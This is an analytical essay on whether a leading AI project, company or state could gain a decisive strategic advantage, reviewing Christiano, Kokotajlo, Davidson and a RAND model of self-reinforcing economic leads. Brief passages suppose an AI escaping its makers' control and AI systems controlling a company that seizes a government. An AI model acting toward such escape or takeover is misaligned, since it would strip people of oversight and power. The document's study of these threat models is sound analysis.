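A technology is usually worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it, so Christiano expects most inventors to sell or lease their technology. The revenue pays for more research. A project that keeps its innovations for its own use gives up that revenue, and he expects it to fall behind competitors that sell and reinvest. Grace made a similar point about writing. Its inventor could reasonably have seen it as a way to speed up all further progress, but would still probably have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

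War is an exception, because selling technology might strengthen an enemy. Even then, Christiano expects countries to form coalitions and share technology within them, until at most a handful of factions remain. That outcome would be multipolar, though uncomfortable for anyone outside the coalitions.

A rough calculation shows how long hoarding might work. Suppose private methods make each dollar of the hoarder's research worth four of its rival's, but the methods stop improving and investors give the hoarder the same amount every year. The rival starts with the same budget and reinvests its revenue. If the rival's budget doubles every two years, it takes four years to match the hoarder's research effort. If it doubles every three months, it takes six months. The faster the economy grows, the less time a hoarder has before its rival catches up. A hoarder whose private methods kept improving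 would have longer.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that investors might be patient enough to support an unprofitable leading project for about five years. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent, had never made a profit and was losing around a billion dollars a year. Critics replied that in an economy growing very quickly, a backer who was rich at the start could be comparatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo largely accepted this.

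He then suggested a tax-funded government project. It could use every published innovation, keep its own discoveries secret and operate without selling anything. Its budget would grow with the companies the government taxed, so domestic rivals could not easily outgrow it, although rival states could fund projects the same way.

A company may not have to choose between selling and hoarding. Another participant in the discussion noted that Google sells the benefits of its search algorithms without revealing how they work. An AI developer can likewise charge for answers while keeping its training methods and best internal models private. This is probably the most damaging reply to Christiano, because it lets the leader collect the revenue on which his argument depends. The strategy works less well the more rivals can learn from the service itself. Hanson expected sellers to take that risk. He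 forecast that the first company to copy human minds into software would start selling the copies as workers once they cost less than human wages, because the revenue would be too large to refuse even if selling led to more leaks.

### A rival one level behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader at level 30 would dominate rivals at level 29, whatever trade takes place. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI would not quickly produce military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. A leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

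Those who expect no project to get far ahead also argue that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up to it. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, the leader needs more of both for each further step, while a follower can save effort by learning from the leader's models. Followers can also steal those models, or sabotage the leader if they think it is about to win.

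A rival also doesn't need to catch up completely. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), observes that a rival only needs enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since a country can deter a stronger enemy whose arsenal is much larger. Whether the pattern holds for AI depends on whether advanced systems make attack or defence easier, which nobody yet knows.

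The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before its rivals advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This gives governments a reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the projects would finish close together. An AI that escaped its makers' control could still be far ahead of every other AI, and it would then hold the decisive strategic advantage itself.

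They make only modest claims for these arguments. In a table of payoffs for two rival countries, they lower the value of racing while the other country holds back from 4 to 3 to reflect their doubts about dominance. That gives it the same value as both countries holding back. The numbers are only illustrative, but someone who thought a decisive lead was impossible would not have chosen them.

### If growth is superexponential

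If progress accelerates as Bostrom expects, continuity still gives rivals a warning, but it is no longer much reason to expect a close finish, because they can fall far behind even when progress is smooth.

Acceleration also makes it less likely that a rival stays only one level behind. Rivals trail by months, and a six-month lag is one level if each level takes six months, but fifteen levels if each takes twelve days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a fifteen-level gap might be decisive.

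Christiano's argument about scale is stronger than one might expect. In Bostrom's growth model, if productivity is proportional to capability and the follower is six months behind, the leader becomes 10 times as productive as the follower about three weeks before the curve reaches infinity, 100 times as productive about two days before, and 10,000 times as productive about half an hour before. The equation is not trustworthy in that last half hour, so superexponential growth gives little support to the idea that a billion-dollar project could outproduce the world. It gives more support to the idea that one large state could overpower another, since that might need only a tenfold advantage.

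The argument about trade is stronger against a hoarder with a fixed budget, because its competitors' revenues would grow faster and faster. It is much weaker against a government that can tax those revenues or a company that earns them by selling a service.

Hanson's case depends on where the acceleration comes from. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reassesses his 2019 argument for a decisive lead. He imagines a leading project that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public discoveries. He compares the projects to two cars with a strong wind behind them. The wind speeds both up equally, so the car behind covers the distance between them in much less time, even though that distance grows slightly.

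If the leader is three years ahead and shared progress becomes ten times faster, the follower can cover the same ground in under four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need private ideas that would once have taken thirty years to produce. If 90 per cent of progress stays public, even very rapid growth leaves the leader with a short lead in time and only a slightly larger one in ideas. This no longer holds if the leader's own AI starts to find most of the ideas the leader uses and the leader keeps them private.

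## The case that a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive lead

Even if takeoff is gradual and many projects improve side by side for years, one of them might still become able to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's picture, in which AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A few months later he found a serious mistake in his reasoning, which he explained in a January 2021 review of the essay. The remaining argument applies better to states than to companies.

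### What a 30-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo begins with military history, rating countries on the Elo system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939, sent back in time, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Navies changed even faster. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He concludes that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country conquered the world of its own time, because a few leading powers were always at about the same level and kept one another in check.

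These comparisons leave out supplies. One reader objected that the tanks of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because Europe's industry could not have produced enough. Kokotajlo had thought Germany could seize western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, but he conceded he might be wrong.

The 30-year figure also depends on who has the lead. It is plausible for a great power, but a small country might need a much longer lead, and a company with technology 30 years ahead of its time is much weaker than a whole country with it. The figure is therefore little more than a guess for anything smaller than a great power.

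The next step is to adjust for speed. If progress runs ten times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to, so a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was:

lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

This gives three years at 10 times the old pace, one year at 30 times, and a little under four months at 100 times.

Leads of this length are fairly common in technology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A seven-month lead would equal 30 years of Industrial Revolution progress if progress ran about 50 times faster than it did then.

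The leader also has to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought it could do so by hoarding its discoveries, because he expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. He also expected investors or governments to cover the costs. Britain had passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but they failed because spies and entrepreneurs carried the designs abroad. Kokotajlo's reply to this example was that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project, which would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

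Kokotajlo also sketched how this might happen. As progress speeds up, the leading AI companies "go quiet" but keep using everyone else's published research. The frontrunner is a year ahead at first, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months about halfway through. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equal only 5 to 50 years. They reach 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so the sketch works only in the upper part of the range he started with.

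### Leading without out-inventing the world

Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer a claim he often heard, that one project could pull ahead of everyone else only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, several projects discover new technologies, each at its own rate, and each project decides whether to publish or hoard each discovery. A project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard.

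Suppose all the projects together make 1,000 discoveries a year. The leader makes 50 of them and keeps them secret, while the others publish everything. The leader then gains 1,000 new ideas a year and each rival gains 950, so its advantage grows by 50 ideas a year even though it makes only one discovery in twenty. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the advantage grows faster still.

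This answers the objection well, as long as the rivals keep publishing. They could stop the leader from using their work by sharing it only among themselves. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because he believed AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which might itself pull ahead. In that case the lead would still be decisive, but many companies or countries might share it.

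### The mistake about hoarded ideas

In the toy model, a hoarder's lead grows when measured in ideas. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo treated this as a reason to expect the leader to stay the same number of months or years ahead. He calls this his "big mistake" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

He explains it with two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. Suppose each takes 15 seconds to accelerate steadily from a standstill to 108 km/h. When the second car sets off, the first is 9 metres ahead. Once both have reached full speed, it is 90 metres ahead. The distance has grown tenfold, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

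If all projects hoard all their ideas, each can speed up only through its own discoveries. Public ideas, however, speed up the leader and the project behind it at the same time.

As an invented example, suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. Progress then becomes ten times faster.

If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader speeds up first and the follower goes through the same stages three years later. Once both are gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the follower is 3,000 ideas behind, which is still a three-year lag.

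If 90 per cent of new ideas are public, both projects benefit from the speed-up at once. In the first fast year, each project gets 900 public ideas. The follower finds another 100 for itself, and the leader finds 120, because it has a larger stock of ideas to build on. The leader is now 320 ideas ahead, but the follower, at 1,000 ideas a year, can gain that many in less than four months.

| | At the start | After the speed-up, all ideas hoarded | After one fast year, 90 per cent public |
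|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead in ideas** | 300 | 3,000 | 320 |
| **Time lag** | 3 years | 3 years | Under 4 months |

Under Kokotajlo's rule, the leader needs to be three years ahead at this pace. Its lead is that large if all projects keep their ideas secret, but far smaller if most ideas are public.

One reader of the review argued that the essay's main claim still held, since a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought that the argument for the claim now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Faster progress shortens the leader's lead in time, and this effect is stronger when progress is spread more widely among projects. He seems right about this. A decisive lead is still possible, but it is no longer enough to point out that leads of a few months or years are common, because such leads would probably shrink just as they became more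 valuable.

The 90 per cent figure is an assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a similar figure in its model, where the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's work. That figure also rests on assumptions, namely that the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. In a simpler version of the calculation, a lag of four months gives 94 per cent and a lag of eight months gives 58 per cent.

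The two figures also describe different kinds of sharing. Public research helps both projects and continues even if the leader stops work. Copying from the leader helps only the follower, and there is less left to copy as the follower catches up. This is why the follower in the model needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind.

### Whether dominance depends on ideas or on time

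A reader commenting on the review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If so, a leader might keep that ability even as its lead in time shrinks.

Kokotajlo's answer was "maybe". He called his own model "a bit janky" because he had assumed both that dominance came from a lead in time and that the lead needed shrank as progress sped up. He thought it would be better to tie dominance directly to the lead in ideas. Historical data could support this if the years needed for a decisive lead had fallen as fast as the number of new ideas per year had risen.

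His original rule comes close to this. In the example, 30 years at the old pace produce 3,000 ideas, and so do three years at ten times that pace. If both leads are decisive, they have the 3,000 ideas in common. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also measure the lead this way when they suggest that a gap of many capability levels might be decisive where a gap of one would not be.

But counting ideas doesn't make the 2019 argument work. The leader starts 300 ideas ahead of its rival and needs a lead of 3,000 to dominate. If most progress is public, its lead is only 320 ideas after a year of very rapid progress, and its lead in time has collapsed, so it is still far from dominance by either measure. The reader's suggestion does work for a leader that is already far enough ahead when progress speeds up. A project that started 3,000 ideas ahead would keep its advantage even as its lead in time fell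 from 30 years to three.

A lead in time still matters because a project may need months to use its advantage, whether by building weapons, disabling a rival's computers or persuading a government to act, and the rival is catching up throughout. The time lag limits how long the leader has to do what the capability gap makes possible.

A lead in the number of ideas is also an imperfect measure of the capability gap. A leader with 3,000 more ideas than its rival has twice as many if the rival has 3,000, but only 1 per cent more if the rival has 300,000. In the version of the toy model in Kokotajlo's review, each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards, their stocks of ideas grow exponentially and the ratio between any two stays constant. If dominance depends on this ratio, hoarding preserves the leader's advantage without increasing it.

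The ratio rises only if growth is superexponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on self-improving AI, includes an example that is less extreme than Bostrom's growth model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*)

Here *A* is the AI system's capability. It grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date, whereas in Bostrom's model it becomes infinite at a fixed date. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and the follower's is 10. A year later, the leader is at 10,000 and the follower is at 100. After another year, they are at 100 million and 10,000. The follower stays one year behind, while the ratio between their capabilities grows from 10 to 100 to 10,000.

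According to the same paper, self-improving AI could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The calculation above assumes that both projects keep all their ideas secret.

A general measure of capability might also miss what matters most in a conflict. Another reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that progress in each field comes in bursts, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A project that was early to a new field could then have an overwhelming advantage in one important capability, even if it was only slightly ahead overall. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but said that if taking over the world requires many different capabilities, sudden gains by different projects might average out, leaving them fairly close together. He wasn't sure which was more likely.

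### Where Kokotajlo and Christiano agree

When he and Kokotajlo discussed the 2019 essay, Christiano conceded that one major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily. He also expected that gaining such a lead would take less and less time if economic and technological progress accelerated. Kokotajlo was surprised and wondered whether they had been talking past each other. Christiano's doubts were about companies and other small groups.

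A state fits the argument better at nearly every step. The historical evidence for the 30-year figure comes from states. A major power also starts with an army, a considerable share of the world's wealth and the power to tax.

Christiano thought a company would have trouble getting the resources for a decisive lead. If progress depends mainly on computing power, a project would have to account for a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined. He thought anything that large would be a coalition of states, not a single project. Kokotajlo replied that a project might need only more computing power than any one rival, which is much easier to achieve. That might put a company in front, but it wouldn't show that the company could defeat all its rivals together.

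Kokotajlo also noticed that his corrected model seemed to clash with history. Decisive leads look unlikely in the model when progress is widely shared, but he thought rapid takeovers had happened many times and power had become more concentrated. He offered two reasons why companies might still matter.

First, a company wouldn't have to defeat a state if it could take control of one. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, made more effective by new technology, and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagines that AI systems have already taken control of the company. Once it could use the state's army and money, the company would not need a decisive advantage of its own over the whole world.

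This makes the argument about companies more plausible, but it also requires the company to gain control of the government before the government takes control of it. Officials who see the company's AI as a source of military power have a strong reason to act first. Kokotajlo gives no estimate of how likely a company is to succeed. Greater skill at persuasion would help the company, but rival companies and government agencies would probably have capable AI too. An advantage in persuasion might also fail against officials backed by the police and the courts.

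His other reason is that even a gradual takeoff might be uneven. He thinks that if one corporation were doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't show how he arrived at 30 per cent, but we can roughly check it with the toy model.

Suppose the leading company makes 30 per cent of all discoveries and its nearest rival makes 10 per cent. Both keep their discoveries secret, everyone else publishes, and neither company copies or rediscovers the other's ideas. The leader's advantage over its rival then grows by 20 per cent of the world's total progress. If the world progresses at ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, the lead grows each year by two years of progress at the old pace. Starting level, the leader would take 15 years to build a lead of 30 such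 years. At 50 times the old pace it would take three years, and at 100 times it would take eighteen months.

A company doing 30 per cent of the world's research could gain a decisive lead if progress is very fast, but probably not if it is only ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. The company would need less time if it started with a lead or if its discoveries helped it make more of them, and more time if its secrets leaked. The research would also have to be relevant to power in general. A company might do 30 per cent of the world's AI research but very little of the world's research on weapons, robots or energy, and would then need its AI to make up the difference.

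## Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by producing nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson considers this route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

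### Why the larger economy pulls away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change.

Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), if machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then turn its output into more machine workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more workers. He thinks this loop, together with the feedback already present in economies, would make growth superexponential. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

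His graphs use the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output *t* years later, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The percentage growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country produces 60 per cent of world output and a second produces the other 40 per cent, and they neither trade with nor copy each other. If *k* is 0.0005, the first initially grows by 3 per cent a year and the second by 2 per cent.

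| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output four months after the last row. By then the follower has tripled its output to 120, so it is richer than ever but produces almost none of the world's output. Like the second of Bostrom's cyclists, it has followed the same curve as the leader, reaching each level of output 16 years and 8 months later.

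No real economy could follow the curve to infinite output, but the argument holds without it. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at a steady growth rate of 3 per cent. If both economies speed up until they double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large and giving it over 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible.

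Very fast growth alone would not have this effect. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Without new technology, such an economy could double its output about once a year. Binder points out that a two-year head start at that constant rate would mean four times the production.

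Suppose a country with a quarter of world output got that head start while everyone else stood still. Its output would grow from 25 units to 100 while the others' stayed at 75, giving it 57 per cent of the total. Its share would stop rising once the others began doubling every year too. This estimate is generous, because the robots and factories have to be built first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first, then another two years to double again. But he expects new technology to transform production after a few doublings, and growth might accelerate then.

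### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined output, so the largest trading bloc should grow fastest, regardless of which country is largest.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded only with each other, their bloc would start three times as large and grow three times as fast. With the same *k* as before, the bloc would reach infinite output after 27 years, by which time American output would have grown by only 50%. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

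He thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent. If US output grew by a similar factor of eight relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would rise from a quarter to about 70 per cent. The same growth would take China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half, so it is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to a large majority.

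A bloc of countries might already have a majority of world output. Forethought gives shares of about 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 per cent, so losing even Australia would leave the bloc short of half.

Such a narrow majority would also take a very long time to produce a dominant share of world output. Under Davidson's equation, a country that starts with 60 per cent of world output must grow 16-fold to reach 90 per cent, while a bloc that starts with 50.5 per cent must grow about 400-fold. The threshold of one half identifies the winner only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough, and a bloc barely above it could reach physical limits first.

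### Supplies no country makes alone

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but growth requires many different products, and no country makes all of them. Davidson's main example is computer chips, which depend on manufacturing steps in many countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips.

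Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, so a country with most of world output would still have most of it afterwards. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, since the leader's output might then grow more slowly for a while rather than fall. The leader could also use the threat of ending trade to negotiate a deal under which trade continued and it still outgrew the others.

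This reply assumes that a break would hurt everyone about equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would be level. The damage would also persist, because growth depends on output in Davidson's equation, so an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also grows at a third of its former rate. He describes a few weeks of slower growth as a small sacrifice for dominance, but the slowdown would be that short only if the economy were already doubling in weeks when the break came.

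*How to make the future better* suggests that democracies other than the United States could build up their role in the chip supply chain in advance, as one way to stop a single country from becoming dominant after AGI. A leader that relies on other countries for more steps in the chain has to share more of its gains with them.

### Keeping technology at home

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. As in Kokotajlo's model of shared ideas, a leader cannot stay far ahead if others can quickly use most of its advances.

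He expects trade in AI services to spread the technology even if one country has a large lead. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. If several companies offered similar services, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. In any case, German factories would produce the first advanced robots, which could build the next generation there.

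A private company has little reason to turn down a profitable sale to a foreign buyer. Both sides profit, but the sale spreads know-how through the buyer's country and reduces the seller's country's future share of world output. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world therefore has to accept being poorer for a time than it could have been. The US government, for example, would have to block many sales that would make Americans richer, and it would risk losing the customers to Chinese AI companies.

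How much foreign factories would help followers depends on what AI the followers can use. Engineers working at human speed might take months to understand a machine designed by a superintelligent system, and the leader could have replaced it by then. Followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy the machine much faster, so a leader that sold its best AI abroad would be helping them catch up.

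Davidson doubts that the United States as it is today would make the necessary effort, partly because shutting out other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values. He describes two situations in which it might. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, which would let the group block any trade it wanted to. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He considers the second the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest.

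Authoritarian governments might find it easier to direct a whole economy towards one goal. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such governments could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. The governments' advantage would be greater if the slow step were building factories than if it were designing the AI to run them.

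### Whether the winners would split

The essay's last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. If 100 people each control an equal share of world output, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 could do it again. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson offers four reasons they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or AI might help its members make promises they could not break. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from splitting off. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

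Government power is a good answer for a country that produces more than half of world output by itself, but no country currently does. The coalition that does includes several governments, and its share is barely more than half. If any member left, the others would lose their majority, so even a small country could threaten to leave and demand a large share of the gains.

### Energy and materials in space

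A country could also increase its share by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than all its rivals.

Whether space resources would help a leader pull ahead depends on how countries divide them. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, its share would stay the same. Rivals would have strong reason to resist a larger claim. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. A later Forethought podcast lists possible advantages of arriving first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

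Even if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when its technology reaches the limits of what is possible. Other countries will eventually match its technology, but if it has used its lead to claim 90 per cent of the solar system, they will have only the remaining tenth of the resources.

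A model that stops when the leader finishes can hide this difference. The main version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* stops there, which the paper calls a substantive assumption and "not a result of the model". In Davidson's argument, claiming space is one thing that could justify the assumption.

Commenters discussing this idea under the online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagreed about how much outer space would matter. One doubted that a single actor could dominate permanently, citing the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and the damage caused by radiation. Another guessed that Earth had enough room for growth to give a leader a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. If the second commenter is right, rules for dividing the solar system would come too late to prevent dominance.

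### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals.

It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, machines and infrastructure. Davidson values this at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. The company would have to start with a smaller amount and use it to build more:

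$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

If its monopoly lasted another nine months after it had acquired the first trillion, its capital would have to double every month.

*The industrial explosion*, another essay on automated industry, estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the mental work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. A shortage of high-precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

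Davidson bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI. He later added that the nine months should begin after a burst of self-improvement in AI software, because the company would then have much better AI for designing robots, and so he raised his estimate of the company's chances. The company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals, because it has a single management. But it would have to build an industrial base larger than the rest of the world's without its own government stepping in.

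### A model of a lead that feeds itself

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so he has to use his judgement to account for diffusion. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models acceleration and copying together. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Such a lead need not give the leader power to coerce others, and Sytsma takes no position on whether it would.

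The model follows a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc. It tracks three gaps between them: Δ*x* in the quality of their technology, Δ*z* in how widely they use AI, and Δ*h* in the hardware available to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The leader begins with a temporary advantage, and once that has faded the gaps change as follows:

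dΔ*x*/d*t* = *λ*₁Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*

dΔ*z*/d*t* = *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ*₂Δ*z* − *τ* × (Δ*z* − Δ*h*, if positive)

dΔ*h*/d*t* = *μ*Δ*y* + *λ*₃Δ*h*

In the first equation, *β* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it. *λ*₁ measures how the size of the technology gap affects the gap's growth. It is negative if copying closes the gap, and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement by more than copying can offset.

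The second equation describes how much AI is used. Better AI gets more use, at a rate *ρ*, while *λ*₂ is negative because followers catch up in adopting it. If the leader's advantage in use exceeds its advantage in hardware, *τ* holds back the advantage in use. Δ*h* then also replaces Δ*z* in the first equation, because a country learns only from AI that it can run.

In the third equation, which covers investment, Δ*y* is the income gap and *μ* is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. *λ*₃ is negative, so a hardware advantage fades unless the leader keeps adding to it.

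Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and that *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both negative. The lead still feeds itself if

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

The left side multiplies the two effects by which technology and use strengthen each other, and the right side multiplies the two forces that close the gaps. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2, each gap would halve on its own in about three and a half years. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the gaps close. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the gaps grow, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

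Scarce hardware can slow this process, but it can also protect the leader, whose higher income buys hardware that the follower can't afford. The leader then uses more AI, learns more from it and earns more. In the model, this loop sustains itself if

*β* × *μ* > *λ*₁ × (*λ*₃ + *μ*)

If *λ*₁ is positive, the lead grows superexponentially because the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially. The ratio could go, for example, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256 in equal steps of time.

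### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered initial advantages lasting 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with investment responding either quickly or slowly. Averaged over all of these, the results were:

| Course of the gap | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| It tends to close | 21% |
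| The lead feeds itself but is below 100-fold after 20 years | 28% |
| The lead feeds itself and reaches 100-fold within 20 years | 51% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 per cent. The length of the head start made almost no difference to how often the gap closed, because in the equations the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the size of the lead affects only how soon it becomes large.

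Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive *λ*₁, meaning that AI progress fed itself. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 from the loop between technology and use alone. In a short article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when AI progress feeds itself and about 14.5 years when it doesn't.

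### How much the sampled ranges decide

These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the model's parameters, so they are not real-world probabilities. *λ*₁ was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five draws out of eight. Under the model's stability conditions and the other ranges, a positive *λ*₁ always makes the lead self-reinforcing. The range chosen for *λ*₁ therefore determined the outcome of more than 60 per cent of runs in advance.

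The results are more informative when split by the sign of *λ*₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of these (78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did (between 5 and 6 per cent). Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10 per cent chance, and accepted the other ranges, would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time instead of half the time. The simulations are good evidence that extreme gaps are much more likely if AI progress is self-reinforcing, but they provide no evidence about how likely self-reinforcing progress is.

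The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes it improve four times as fast. The report then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying:

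1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53

The two fractions are largely guesses. The result is also how much the gap grows each year, whereas the model multiplies *λ*₁ by the existing gap. These are the same only when Δ*x* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. When Δ*x* is 5, a *λ*₁ of 0.50 adds 2.5 to the gap each year, about five times as much as the estimate supports. This probably makes the largest gaps in the simulations grow too quickly.

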